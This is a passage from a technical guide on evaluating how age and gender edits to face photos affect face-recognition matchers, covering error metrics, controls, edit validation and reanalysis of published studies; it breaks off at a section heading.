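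CAPNIR also differs from FNIR in that it describes the entire system, including any mechanism for detecting disguises and printed photos, while FNIR describes only the comparison algorithm. If a camera detects a mask and returns no name, the result might count as non-identification under the definition's wording, even though the concealer did not want to trigger an alarm. A tester using CAPNIR should therefore report blocked attempts separately. FNIR is the right term for the 400 uploaded files.

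### When scores and ranks disagree

The conclusion of *Analysis of Adversarial Image Manipulations* (Lo, Pangelinan and King, 2023) changes with the choice of measure. The researchers enrolled one photo of each of 500 celebrities in a commercial matcher from Rank One and searched with another. They then altered the search photos in seven ways: two brightness changes, four Instagram-style colour filters, and a "cloak" of tiny pixel changes intended to mislead face recognition. None of these was meant to change apparent age or gender, so the results are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting what a demographic edit would do.

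Before any alteration, rank-1 accuracy was 99.6%, and the worst-placed mate ranked 42nd. With the X-Pro II filter, which darkens the corners and deepens the shadows, rank-1 accuracy was still 99.6%, but the worst-placed mate ranked 108th. Rank-1 accuracy alone would miss this change. The worst rank could overstate the filter's effect, because it describes only one of the two people, out of 500, whose mates didn't rank first.

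The worst rank is also erratic across the other alterations. The Earlybird filter lowered the average same-person score by 0.82%, about twice as much as X-Pro II, but the worst rank improved to 31. The cloak lowered the average by 2.73%, the most of any alteration. It also produced the worst rank of all, 134, even though one more mate ranked first than with the untouched photos. The complete match curve would show whether the filters moved many mates a little or one mate a lot.

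Lo and colleagues also compared each probe with nine other photos of the same person. At a threshold of 0.8, X-Pro II increased the share of wrongly rejected pairs by 34.5%, which sounds far worse than an average score drop of 0.42%. The printed rates rise from 0.0357% to 0.048%, or about 1.6 to 2.2 of the 4,500 same-person pairs, but rejected pairs come only in whole numbers. The percent signs may be a mistake, in which case the true rates would be 3.57% and 4.8%. The 34.5% increase could therefore mean less than one extra failure or more than fifty.

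An average score drop has a different problem. It doesn't show how the drop is spread across the scores. Suppose every mate scores 0.82 before an edit and the threshold is 0.60. One edit takes 0.20 off every score, so all the mates end at 0.62 and the system still finds everyone. Another takes 0.40 off half of the scores and leaves the rest unchanged. The average drop is the same, but the system now misses half of the people.

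Readers also can't compare score drops between matchers, because each matcher has its own scale, but they can compare false match rates. In Grother's comparison of the two John Lennon portraits, an algorithm that Cogent delivered in 2014 gave a score of 2521, and Paravision's gave 0.4118. On the Cogent algorithm, 48% of different-person pairs would score at least as high as the portraits did, compared with fewer than one in two million on Paravision's. A tester with enough different-person pairs can describe an edit in the same way, for example by reporting that one stranger in a million would have outscored the mate before the edit and one in a thousand would afterwards.

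### Separating the edit from the editor

The FNIR after the gender edit is 35 percentage points higher than after reconstruction. To work out how precise that figure is, the tester has to follow each photo through both versions, since two tests with the same totals can contain different patterns. Suppose the results were these:

| | Identified after gender edit | Missed after gender edit | Total |
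|---|---|---|---|
| Identified after reconstruction | 236 | 144 | 380 |
| Missed after reconstruction | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Only the photos whose result changed affect the difference. The gender edit lost 144 people whom the system could still find after reconstruction, and it recovered four, perhaps because the editor happened to produce a cleaner picture the second time. If b is the number lost and c the number recovered, the difference and its standard error are

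difference = (b − c) / n = (144 − 4) / 400 = 35 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(148 − 49) / 400 ≈ 2.5 points

The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, either way, so the edit's effect beyond reconstruction is probably between 30 and 40 points. The interval around the FNIR of 40% is also about 5 points either way.

The comparison has to be paired because people and photos differ so much. If the tester reconstructed photos of one group and edited photos of another, the second group might simply have had older gallery photos or worse lighting. Pairing rules out that explanation and makes small effects easier to detect. For example, reconstruction raised FNIR from 2% to 5%. If all eight people missed in the unedited photos were missed again after reconstruction, the paired interval for that 3-point rise is ±1.7 points. Treating the two sets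 as unrelated would widen it to ±2.5 points, making it much less clear that reconstruction did any harm. For the 35-point effect, pairing hardly changes the width of the interval.

These calculations assume one probe per person. Four photos each of 100 people would also make 400 probes, but the uncertainty would be greater because photos of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The tester could estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people, keeping all of each person's photos together.

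An interval of this kind applies only to the editor tested. ISO/IEC warns that error rates for one set of attack instruments can't be assumed to apply to another, and that another laboratory may not reproduce them. Each additional species also needs its own sample, so testing three editors at four strengths each, with 400 edited photos per condition, takes 4,800 photos.

### The size of the gallery

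A gallery of 1,000 is convenient for a test but tiny by police standards. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen stranger outscores the mate, and the strangers are independent of one another, the mate ranks first with probability

P(first) = (1 − q)^(N − 1)

and on average q(N − 1) strangers rank above it. Imagine that before an edit one stranger in ten million would outscore a particular mate, and that after it one in 10,000 would. Among 1,000 people, the mate's chance of ranking first falls from 99.99% to about 90%. Among a million people, it starts at about 90% and falls to practically zero, with about 100 strangers ahead of the mate on average.

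The threshold depends on the gallery as well. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the relationship for systems that compare the probe separately with every entry:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When FMR is much smaller than 1/N, FPIR is roughly N × FMR. An FPIR of 1% with 1,000 people therefore corresponds to an FMR of about one in 100,000. At the same threshold, a search of a million people would almost always return somebody by mistake. Getting back to 1% would require an FMR of one in 100 million, and so a stricter threshold and more missed mates. An FNIR of 40% in the small gallery would therefore probably underestimate the FNIR in the large one.

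The small test can't measure how large the underestimate is, because comparing each of 400 probes with 999 strangers gives just under 400,000 different-person comparisons. That is enough to roughly estimate an FMR of one in 100,000 but far too few for one in 100 million. The formula also doesn't apply to every matcher. According to NIST, a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and some adjust their scores so that FPIR stays about the same as the gallery grows. For those, the tester has to run searches in galleries of different sizes.

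The chance of a false match also depends on who is in the gallery. NIST extends the approximation to groups by multiplying the number of people in each group by the rate at which the probe's group falsely matches them, then adding the results. Suppose a gallery has 900 men and 100 women, and the FMR is one in 100,000 within a gender and one in a million across genders. An unedited man who is not enrolled has about a 0.9% chance of falsely matching somebody. If an edit made his photo behave entirely like a woman's, the chance would be about 0.2%, because fewer people in the gallery would resemble him. If a man with the same edit were enrolled, other people's photos would be less likely to outrank his own than in a gallery of 900 women and 100 men. Reports of rank-1 accuracy for a gender edit should therefore include the gallery's composition.

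### Default thresholds

A tester who leaves a commercial matcher at its default threshold can measure its FNIR but doesn't know the corresponding FPIR. Suppose that at their default thresholds, one matcher misses 40% of edited probes with an FPIR of 1%, and another misses 25% with an FPIR of 10%. The second may miss fewer only because it returns names more readily, not because it is more resistant to the edits. With both set to an FPIR of 1%, the second might miss 45%.

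The solution is to search for people who are not enrolled, choose the same FPIR for both matchers and adjust each threshold to reach it. This requires many searches, because even if 400 of them return nobody, the true FPIR could still be as high as about 0.75%. The ten false positives in 1,000 searches from the invented test are compatible with a true FPIR of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Operators face the same problem, and one goal of NIST's 2024 test of faces in video was the ability to target a specific FPIR. The test did not cover detecting evasion. A May 2026 NIST results page for an iris matcher is a good model for reporting. It gives FNIR at FPIRs of 1% and 0.1%, each with a confidence interval, the miss rates within the first 1, 10 and 100 places, and the gallery size of 500,000 people. A report on demographic edits could use the same layout, with columns for unedited, reconstructed and edited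 probes.

The tester should also search with edited photos of people who are not enrolled. An edit that helps one person avoid a match may make the photo match somebody else, who could then face questions about a picture they have never seen.

### Averages over people and edits

Suppose the 400 probes show 200 men and 200 women, and the system misses 120 of the men after the gender edit but only 40 of the women. The overall FNIR is 40%, but it is 60% for men and 20% for women. The reconstruction results also need to be split by group, because an editor may damage one group's photos more than another's even when no change is requested. The confidence intervals are wider for smaller groups, at about 7 percentage points either way for the men and between 5 and 6 for the women.

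NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) reports identification errors by race and sex for this reason, with separate results for ranks and thresholds. False positives vary as well. For one algorithm in Grother's slides, the false match rate at a single threshold ranged from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,550 among men aged 20 to 35, depending on where they were born. A tester comparing how well an edit works on two groups should therefore report both kinds of error for each.

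Averaging over different edits can hide even more. ISO/IEC gives the example of two detection systems that each face ten kinds of attack. One detects 90% overall because it catches every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth. The other detects 85% of each kind. The first has the better average, but anyone who discovers the tenth attack can defeat it every time. A matcher that handles nine age and gender edits and fails on the tenth would likewise have a good average, so the report should give the FNIR for each edit separately.

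## Making the edits and checking that they worked

An error rate for "the gender edit" means little unless the tester can say which editor made the edit, how strong it was, and whether the faces look more feminine and are otherwise unchanged. Editors work in different ways, which affects how closely a tester can control them and how they tend to fail.

### How editors change a face

Banerjee and colleagues used two editors, AttGAN and STGAN, that change a photo according to a list of attributes. AttGAN compresses the photo into a set of features, then rebuilds it from those features and a list of ones and zeros for attributes such as male, young and moustache. To make a man look more feminine, the user submits the whole list with "male" switched from 1 to 0. STGAN gives closer control because it takes only the difference between the old list and the new one, which here is −1 for "male" and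 0 for everything else. If a man with a moustache is wrongly listed as having none, AttGAN may remove it, while STGAN has no instruction to change it. AttGAN also loses fine detail when it compresses the photo, and its gender edits tend to have more visible flaws.

Other editors use a GAN that generates a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. Changing the code changes the face, so the problem is to find which change makes a face look older. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, generated 100,000 faces, used software to label their age and gender, and fitted linear models that predict the labels from the codes. The direction in which predicted age rises fastest is the age direction, n. If a face has code w, the edited face has code

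w′ = w + αn

where α is the strength of the edit. A negative α makes the face younger. To edit a real photo, the software must first find a code that reproduces it, and the reproduction is rarely exact.

The directions for different attributes also overlap. *AttDiff-GAN* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared several editors, and all three that rely on such directions added glasses to a face they were supposed to age. If the age and glasses directions, n_age and n_glasses, each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c, moving a face a distance α towards "older" also moves it αc towards "glasses". A tester can remove the overlap by using n_age − c × n_glasses as the age direction, but this only works for attributes that somebody has labelled.

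Diffusion models can be adapted for ageing. *TimeMachine* (Mi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) kept an existing image generator unchanged and trained extra modules to steer it. The modules receive a description of the photo, the target age (in words and as a set of numbers averaged over many faces of that age), and an identity embedding from a matcher. Mi and colleagues used TimeMachine and six other methods to edit 500 celebrity portraits to seven target ages between 10 and 70. According to an age estimator, TimeMachine missed the target by 3.1 years on average.

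PhotoMaker, a general tool for generating new pictures of a given person, missed the target age by 20.8 years on average, and by almost 38 years when the target was 70. Its faces were also the least similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35 on the open-source matcher AdaFace, compared with 0.68 for TimeMachine. PhotoMaker would have seemed the strongest of the seven ageing attacks if judged only by match scores, even though it mostly failed to make people look old.

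TimeMachine's identity embedding creates the opposite problem. An editor trained to use a matcher's embedding will tend to preserve the features that matchers rely on. If the match score barely falls, that may be because of the editor, and the matcher could still be vulnerable to a phone app without an identity embedding. Testing one editor with an identity embedding and one without would help show how much the embedding affects the score.

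Text-guided editors need only a written instruction, though some, such as InstructPix2Pix, also have separate settings for how strongly to apply it and how closely to follow the original photo. Huang and colleagues found that changing only the random noise from which the editor starts could make the edit fail or visibly degrade the picture. They considered a large test unfeasible because each photo needed so much tuning to get good results. An evaluator can still run one by fixing the settings in advance, making several versions of each photo with different random noise, and counting the failures. Choosing the best-looking version of each photo would simulate a more patient attacker.

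| Kind of editor | How to set the strength | How to request no change | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute list (AttGAN, STGAN) | Often just on or off | Submit the original list, or a difference of zero | Lost detail; beards and makeup change with gender |
| Latent direction | Choose α | Set α to 0 | Inexact reproduction; overlapping attributes |
| Diffusion model adapted for ageing | Enter a target age | Enter the current apparent age | May protect the match score |
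| Text-guided | Wording, sometimes a setting | Ask for the same photo back | Unstable results; unrequested changes |

Realism and control usually matter more than speed when choosing an editor. Huang and colleagues timed older GAN editors at 0.015 to 0.28 seconds per image and diffusion editors at 3.3 to 5.8 seconds, but even at 5.5 seconds each, 4,800 edits would take only a little over seven hours. To find out what an ordinary user could do, a tester should choose a popular text-guided editor and record its version, since vendors replace these models often. An editor with a numerical age setting is more useful for measuring how the matcher responds to age itself.

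### Why one strength is not enough

Banerjee and colleagues switched each attribute fully on or off, so their results give only one point per attribute and can't show whether half the change would have lowered the match score half as much or almost as much. An evaluator needs to test each edit at several strengths to see how the score falls as the face changes.

The horizontal axis of that curve should show how much the face appears to have changed, which may differ from the editor's setting. Liang and colleagues made series of five faces, from youngest to oldest, by taking equal steps along the age direction. They warn that equal steps can produce unequal changes, because attributes change faster in some parts of the latent space than in others. To check, they asked nine people to rate the age of each face on a five-point scale from child to senior.

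Suppose a tester edits the same probes with two editors and measures both the apparent change in age and the average score against the mate. These numbers are invented:

| Years requested | Editor A: years added | Editor A: mate score | Editor B: years added | Editor B: mate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reconstruction) | 0 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.76 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.74 | 20 | 0.65 |
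| 40 | 20 | 0.70 | 39 | 0.58 |

When asked to add 40 years, editor B lowers the score to 0.58 and editor A to 0.70. But B adds almost twice as many years as A, and it lowers the score before adding any. When both editors have made people look 20 years older, A's score is 0.08 below its reconstruction score and B's is only 0.05 below, so A's edits do more harm per year. That comparison is more useful for studying how the matcher responds to ageing, but an attacker would still prefer B because its scores are lower in every row.

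Plotting match scores against the requested age can also hide failed edits. CUSP, one of the GANs in the TimeMachine comparison, missed its target by about 3 to 7 years for ages from 20 to 60, but by 20 years for a target of 10 and 40 years for a target of 70. Because the edited faces didn't look as young or as old as requested, the line could flatten at both ends and make the matcher look surprisingly good with children and the elderly.

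The shape of the curve can suggest why it falls. A large drop between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the editor is the cause. A steady fall after that suggests that the matcher is responding to the change in appearance. A sudden fall at one edit strength is a reason to look at the pictures, since the editor may have started to distort the face or replace it with a different one.

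### The reconstruction control

Every series should start with a reconstruction control. Ramesh and colleagues used one in CounterFace, their set of edited faces for testing matchers. For the edits made with StyleCLIP, which edits faces through a GAN's latent space, they first found a latent code for each starting face and rebuilt the face from it. They used the rebuilt picture as the "before" image, so any damage from the rebuilding affected both pictures in the pair.

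That method isolates the effect of the edit well, but it leaves out part of an attack. The gallery contains an ordinary, unedited photo, and the attacker benefits from any damage the editor does to the probe. A test of evasion should therefore compare the original, reconstructed and edited probes with the same untouched gallery photo, preferably one taken on a different occasion. If the probe is an edited copy of the gallery photo, the two pictures share their pose, lighting and camera, which makes them unrealistically easy to match.

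With text-guided editors, the control may miss damage that occurs only when the editor follows an instruction. One solution is to add a sham edit, such as changing the shirt's colour, which makes the editor process the picture without requesting any change to the face. If the sham edit lowers the match score by 0.10 and the age edit lowers it by 0.15, the tester can confidently attribute no more than about a third of the age edit's drop to ageing.

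### What edits to hair and hats cost

Nair and colleagues' August 2026 evaluation of text-guided editors shows why a sham edit is worth the effort. It covers about a million images but uses age and gender only to group people for comparison, not as edits to test. Nair and colleagues deliberately left out makeup and changes to the jaw or nose, but they included beards and moustaches, which can make a face look more masculine.

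To measure the loss of identity, they used an open-source matcher to compare each edited picture with a set of reference photos of the same celebrity, and kept the highest cosine similarity. They called this the facial similarity score, or FSS. The overall loss was the average percentage drop from the starting score across the four edits:

Drop = (1/4) × Σ (FSS₀ − FSSₖ) / FSS₀ × 100%

where FSS₀ is the score before editing and FSSₖ the score after edit k. If a photo started at 0.97 and scored 0.75, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.65 after the four edits, the drop would be 28%. The last picture has lost more than that, 33%, because the formula averages over all four steps.

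These are the average drops on one of the two photo collections:

| Editor | Hair edits | Glasses and hats | Head position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kontext-Pro | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| Nano Banana | 23% | 34% | 32% |
| Bagel-Edit | 19% | 27% | 53% |
| Qwen-Edit | 28% | 28% | 48% |
| Flux-Dev | 89% | 90% | 90% |

When asked only for new hair, glasses or a hat, every editor except Flux-Dev, which often produced cartoonish pictures, lowered the similarity score by between a fifth and a third. For every editor, the score fell most at the first edit, when the photograph became a generated picture, as one would expect if much of the loss came from redrawing the face. But the evaluation had no reconstruction control, in which the editor redraws the photograph without changing anything, so it can't separate that loss from the effect of the first haircut or hat. A few sequences included a similar step,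 such as an instruction to keep a baseball hat that the editor had just added, but the averages combine those steps with real edits.

The high starting scores probably exaggerate the loss. Nair and colleagues used only photos that scored above 0.95 in one collection and above 0.85 in the other, whereas Ramesh and colleagues set AdaFace's threshold at 0.467 to keep false matches to one in 1,000. Scales differ between matchers, but a score above 0.95 suggests that some reference photos were nearly identical to the starting photo, in which case any new picture would score lower. A 30% fall from 0.97 leaves a score of 0.68, which might still be well above the threshold for a match, so the percentages are a poor measure of how many people a search would miss.

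Nair and colleagues also checked whether glasses and hats lower the score by covering part of the face. Starting photos with these accessories averaged 96.8%, the same as those without. However, every photo in that comparison had already scored above 95%, so the check could not have shown a large difference.

The losses varied by group. Qwen-Edit preserved women's faces less well than men's in several tests, and in one collection most of the other editors did worse with people in their fifties than with those in their twenties. Results for the sham edit should therefore be split by group, like those for the reconstruction.

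### Three checks for an edited face

Researchers who edit one feature to see how software responds call the result a counterfactual. Ramesh and colleagues require a counterfactual face to be valid, correct and specific. Valid means that it has no unnatural artefacts and still shows the same person, correct means that the intended attribute has changed, and specific means that nothing else has changed.

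To build CounterFace, the researchers generated faces of 150 people in each of eight groups, defined by sex and ethnicity, with six pictures per person. They then edited every picture for 20 attributes, which gave 144,000 pairs of faces. Software first looked for artefacts. Multimodal language models then checked both pictures for each attribute on the list, to confirm that only the intended one had changed. For each combination of attribute and group, the researchers picked the model that agreed best with human labels. They stopped at 75 good pairs per combination, a target they reached for 153 of the 160.

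Of the 26,733 pairs that passed the checks for artefacts and for the intended change, only 11,821 (44%) also passed the check for unintended changes. The success rate varied widely with the edit requested. On average, 86% of the edits that added or removed glasses passed all the checks, compared with 38% for heavy makeup. For goatees on white women, the figure was 13%.

If only 13% of the edits pass the checks, the faces that remain may be unusual, and the evasion result applies only to them. A tester should report how many edits failed each check and give the match results with and without the failed edits, since someone who wants to avoid identification may not care that the editor also changed their earrings.

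CounterFace covers beards, makeup and long hair, but not age or gender edits. Applying the checks to age and gender edits requires further decisions.

Age estimators can be used to check an age edit, but their results differ. TimeMachine's average error was 3.1 years when measured with MiVOLO, the estimator that had labelled its training photos, and between 4.1 and 8.8 years when measured with four others. The MiVOLO figure may be lower partly because TimeMachine learned from MiVOLO's labels, including any errors in them. Taking the median of several independent estimators is safer. On 10,000 photos from the training collection, the other four estimators each differed from MiVOLO by 4.6 to 5.2 years on average, but their median differed by only 3.5.

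A gender classifier can mislead in the same way. Huang and colleagues removed the part of their editor's training that made it preserve the rest of the photo. A separate classifier then found the requested change in only 28% of the pictures, down from 97%. They suspect that the weakened editor had learned to produce pictures that the classifier used in its training would mislabel. An evaluator should use a classifier that played no part in the editor's training, and look at a sample of the pictures. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, for example, the editors often made the frames or lenses of people's glasses paler instead of removing the glasses.

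Specificity is harder to judge for gender, because someone has to decide which attributes count as part of it. Ramesh and colleagues kept a list of related attributes that could change together. For a gender edit, a strict list might allow changes to face shape but not to hair length, beard or makeup, while a broad list would allow all of them. A tester can use both, the strict list to study the matcher and the broad one to test a popular app, as long as both lists are finished before the results come in.

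Automated checks for unwanted changes are useful but imperfect. Nair and colleagues recorded these changes in a table with a row for each requested feature and a column for each feature that changed, so one cell might count how often a request for red hair also produced stubble. The language model that filled in the table agreed with human annotators on about 80% of 2,400 judgements, but it detected only 13 of the 65 faces that people described as looking left. It was also limited to a list of 35 kinds of feature, so it could not record the toothbrush that Qwen-Edit drew when asked for a toothbrush moustache.

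### Why a matcher should not judge identity

Ramesh and colleagues chose not to use another matcher to check that an edited face still showed the same person, because the check would have discarded faces that the matcher could not recognise. The remaining set would then have favoured faces that are easy for matchers to recognise.

Suppose the matcher under test misses 40 of 100 edited faces. The tester then uses a second matcher to remove edits that it judges to show a different person. Because the two matchers are similar, the second rejects 30 of the 40 missed faces and only 5 of the other 60. The first matcher misses 10 of the remaining 65 faces, so the test reports a 15% miss rate even though the attack works 40% of the time.

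*How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averaged the results of three matchers when comparing ways of hiding identity, because some methods are designed to fool one specific matcher. An average is harder to fool, but it will still be wrong if all three matchers respond too strongly to gender, which is likely if they were trained on similar photos.

A high automatic identity score doesn't guarantee that people will see the same person, either. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) tested edits that changed how attractive, dominant or trustworthy faces looked. For dominance, the versions of the editor trained to preserve identity scored between 0.91 and 0.93, but participants agreed that the edit had kept the person's identity in only 60% of the pairs. They agreed in 73% of the pairs for attractiveness and 86% for trustworthiness.

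Ramesh and colleagues instead adjusted each editor by hand until faces kept their identity, then surveyed people. About three respondents judged each pair, and the survey included both pairs the software had rejected and pairs it had kept. In 95.0% of the pairs, a majority thought the two faces showed the same person. The 96.9% mentioned earlier is the share of pairs in which at least one respondent thought so, which is a lenient standard. The two figures are close, so the conclusion holds under either standard.

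The choice makes more difference for the attribute checks:

| | Majority agreed with the software | At least one respondent agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the software kept | 62.63% | 84.08% |
| Pairs the software rejected | 74.00% | 88.00% |

By majority vote, people disagreed with the software about more than a third of the pairs it had accepted. Some of these disagreements may be the respondents' mistakes, since they had to answer questions about many attributes. But CounterFace's automated checks are clearly better at producing a large collection than at verifying any one picture. A smaller test of age or gender edits could have people examine every face.

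### When the edited face becomes someone else

As an edit gets stronger, fewer people will agree that the photo still shows the same person, from almost everyone at a low strength to almost nobody at a high enough one. There is no sharp boundary, and their judgment depends partly on what "the same person" means.

A later photo could show whether an age edit matches how the person really aged, but there is usually no such photo for a gender edit. Many different feminine faces could reasonably count as versions of the same man, so researchers have to choose a convention for deciding which edited faces keep the original identity. Liang and colleagues treated faces that differed in age, pose, lighting or expression as one identity, but each change of gender as a new one. That rule suits a study of bias, but under it no gender edit could count as evasion, because the matcher would always be right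 to reject the edited face. Their human judges compared only faces of the same apparent gender, so the study doesn't show whether people would have agreed with the rule.

Human judges can determine whether viewers accept two pictures as the same person, and at what edit strength they stop doing so. Liang and colleagues' procedure is a good starting point. Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers discarded the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the rest, so one careless judge had little effect. The answers still had a typical standard deviation of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is slightly more than one step if the five answers are evenly spaced.

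Judges also need a baseline, because people make mistakes with real photos. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* had readers compare pairs of real retinal images as well as edited ones. For two of the three editing methods, they did about as well on the edited pairs as on the real ones. A test of ageing edits could use untouched photos of the same people taken decades apart, mixed with photos of different people who look alike. If judges say that 80% of the real pairs with a thirty-year gap show the same person, and 78% of the edited pairs do, the edit makes people only slightly harder to recognise than real ageing does. But if they also say this of 95% of the look-alike pairs, their answers can't show whether the edit preserved identity.

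Two faces made from one photo may have identical hair, clothes and backgrounds, and a judge may rely on those to match them. Liang and colleagues removed the backgrounds but suggested that hair could still have influenced people. Comparing the edited face with a different photo of the person avoids much of this problem. Liang and colleagues also noted that people recognise faces from their own demographic group more easily, so the mix of judges matters.

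Another option is a line-up. The judge sees the edited face and six ordinary photos, one of the right person and five of similar people, and picks the best match. Guessing would succeed one time in six. A line-up measures how much information about identity survives the edit, without asking anyone to define identity. But a judge can choose correctly without accepting that the two faces belong to the same person, so a line-up works best alongside the direct question of whether they do.

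An evaluator still has to decide when an edited face no longer counts as the same person, but the results can show how much that decision matters. Suppose a search misses 160 of 400 people after a gender edit, a false negative rate of 40%. A majority of judges accept 300 of the edited faces as the same person, and the search misses 90 of those, or 30%, along with 70 of the other 100. The 30% is stronger evidence of a weakness in the matcher, because people could still see the resemblance it missed. The 40% describes what happens to everyone who uses the edit, including those whose photos no longer look like them. Reporting both rates at each edit strength shows whether the matcher starts to fail before people do.

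## What experiments on open-source matchers found

The most detailed published tests of age and gender edits used matchers that anyone can download. Three of these tests, from 2022, 2023 and 2024, have Sudipta Banerjee as first author. All three compared photos one to one, using matchers and editors that have since been surpassed, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. They are still useful because they include enough other edits to show how much of the loss in matching accuracy comes from changing age or gender.

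### GAN edits of celebrity photos

In the 2022 study, Banerjee and colleagues took 2,641 photos of 853 people from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photos. They made 13 separate edits to each photo with AttGAN and again with STGAN. The table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR) at the stricter of the study's two thresholds.

| Edit | AttGAN, ArcFace | AttGAN, VGGFace | STGAN, ArcFace | STGAN, VGGFace |
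|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photos) | 25% | 32% | 25% | 32% |
| Brown hair | 34% | 31% | 19% | 26% |
| Age | 40% | 37% | 22% | 31% |
| Gender | 47% | 43% | 30% | 42% |
| Eyeglasses | 98% | 52% | 31% | 39% |

The gender edit raised ArcFace's FNMR from 25% to 47% when made with AttGAN, but only to 30% with STGAN. A buyer could conclude that ArcFace is very vulnerable to gender edits or barely vulnerable, depending on which editor the tester used.

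The brown-hair row accounts for much of the difference. Changing hair colour should barely affect who someone appears to be, yet AttGAN's brown-hair edit raised ArcFace's FNMR by 9 points. If brown hair is treated as a sham edit and its FNMR as the baseline, the four columns agree much better. The gender edit adds 13, 12, 11 and 16 points, and the age edit adds 6, 6, 3 and 5. Brown hair was one of the mildest edits, which makes these differences look larger, but using black hair gives a similar pattern, 10 to 13 points for gender and 2 to 5 for age.

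Most of the STGAN edits made photos easier to match. For example, ArcFace missed only 18% of pairs after an edit that made the skin paler. This is more likely because some pairs consisted of a photo and its own edited copy, which are unusually easy to match, than because pale skin makes people easier to recognise. If the researchers compared every edited photo with its source, about a quarter of their roughly 10,000 same-person pairs were of this kind. Miss rates in a real attack could therefore be higher.

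The agreement between the columns disappears on a second set of photos. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the AttGAN test on 495 photos of 100 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older collection of news photos. ArcFace missed 17% of the original pairs, 33% after the brown-hair edit, 32% after the age edit and 26% after the gender edit. Both matchers missed fewer pairs after the gender edit than after any of the other 12 edits. ArcFace's miss rate was 7 points lower after the gender edit than after the brown-hair edit, whereas on CelebA it was 13 points higher.

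AttGAN may have damaged the LFW photos more when it changed the hair, or it may have barely changed the apparent gender. The study didn't measure whether the edits had worked, so its results don't show which explanation is right. They do show that a gender effect found with one editor on one collection may not appear on another.

### What the thresholds mean

The 2022 paper gives its stricter threshold as a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01, with no percent sign. If that figure is literal, the matcher wrongly accepts one in a hundred pairs of different people. The two later studies use FMRs of 0.01% and 0.1%, so their stricter threshold would allow false matches at one-hundredth the rate.

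The 2022 thresholds may be missing a percent sign. Banerjee, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Identity-Preserving Aging of Face Images via Latent Diffusion Models*, also ran AttGAN's age edits on CelebA photos and matched them with ArcFace. They reported an average FNMR of 39% at an FMR of 0.01% and 15% at 0.1%. The 2022 figures are 40% at 0.01 and 16% at 0.1. The two studies used different selections of people, but results this close would be a surprising coincidence if the thresholds differed by a factor of a hundred.

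In *Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition*, Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues (2024) credit their new editor with cutting the false non-match rate for eyeglasses edits on LFW by 74 points, from 99% to 25%. The 99% figure comes from the 2022 study, so the comparison requires both studies to have used the same threshold, and ideally the same people. Comparing edits within one study is safer.

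The 2022 study plots a separate error curve for each edit, using that edit's own same-person and different-person scores, so the threshold varies even within the study. An edit can therefore raise the FNMR either by lowering the scores of same-person pairs or by raising those of different-person pairs, which forces the threshold up to keep the FMR constant. When an operator uses a fixed threshold, an edit can make a same-person pair fail only by lowering that pair's score.

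### Diffusion edits

The 2024 study covered 26 edits and 300 people, 100 from each of three photo collections. Its baseline editor, DreamBooth, works differently from AttGAN. It needs ten photos of a person to fine-tune a diffusion model, which then generates new portraits of them from a written prompt, such as one asking for an old person. Because each portrait is new, the pose and lighting can change along with the age.

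Banerjee and colleagues matched the generated pictures with original photos using ArcFace and the newer AdaFace. On LFW, the error rates were at first so high that they removed poor-quality photos, reducing the reference set from 300 to 224. These are the FNMRs that remained:

| Prompt | ArcFace, FMR 0.01% | ArcFace, FMR 0.1% | AdaFace, FMR 0.01% | AdaFace, FMR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photos) | 10% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
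| No change requested | 24% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Female | 59% | 27% | 25% | 14% |
| Male | 83% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Old | 43% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| Young | 40% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Black hair | 87% | 6% | 16% | 11% |

Other results in the table are evidence against attributing the 83% FNMR to apparent gender. Generating a picture with no change requested raised ArcFace's FNMR from 10% to 24%. Asking for black hair raised the rate more than either gender prompt did, and asking for a moustache raised it to 71%. On the CelebA photos, ArcFace's FNMR was 40% for the no-change pictures and 41% with the male prompt.

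The 87% FNMR for black hair falls to 6% at the looser threshold, so most of the same-person scores must lie in the narrow band between the two thresholds. The position of the stricter threshold is also uncertain because the test included only 100 people. If the researchers generated four pictures per person, as in the 2023 study, there would be about 89,000 different-person pairs, and an FMR of 0.01% would allow nine false matches. A few lookalikes could then move the threshold enough to change the FNMR a great deal. The figures at an FMR of 0.1% are more reliable because they rest on ten times as many false matches. At that threshold, the female and male prompts still gave ArcFace the highest FNMRs of the edits in the table, at 27% and 20%.

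Banerjee and colleagues checked the baseline editor's output with DeepFace, an open-source package that estimates age and gender. On LFW, DeepFace labelled 85% of the pictures made with the male prompt as male, but only 22% of those made with the female prompt as female. The editor used the same prompts for everyone, so a man who still looked like a man would count as a success for the male prompt. One would expect these percentages if most of the people were men and the female prompt often failed.

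ArcFace still missed 59% of the matches after the female prompt. If the matching and gender-classification tests used the same pictures, at least 37% of the pictures failed to match even though the classifier didn't see them as female. Many of the missed matches would then have nothing to do with a visible change of gender.

### How a failed edit can look like a robust matcher

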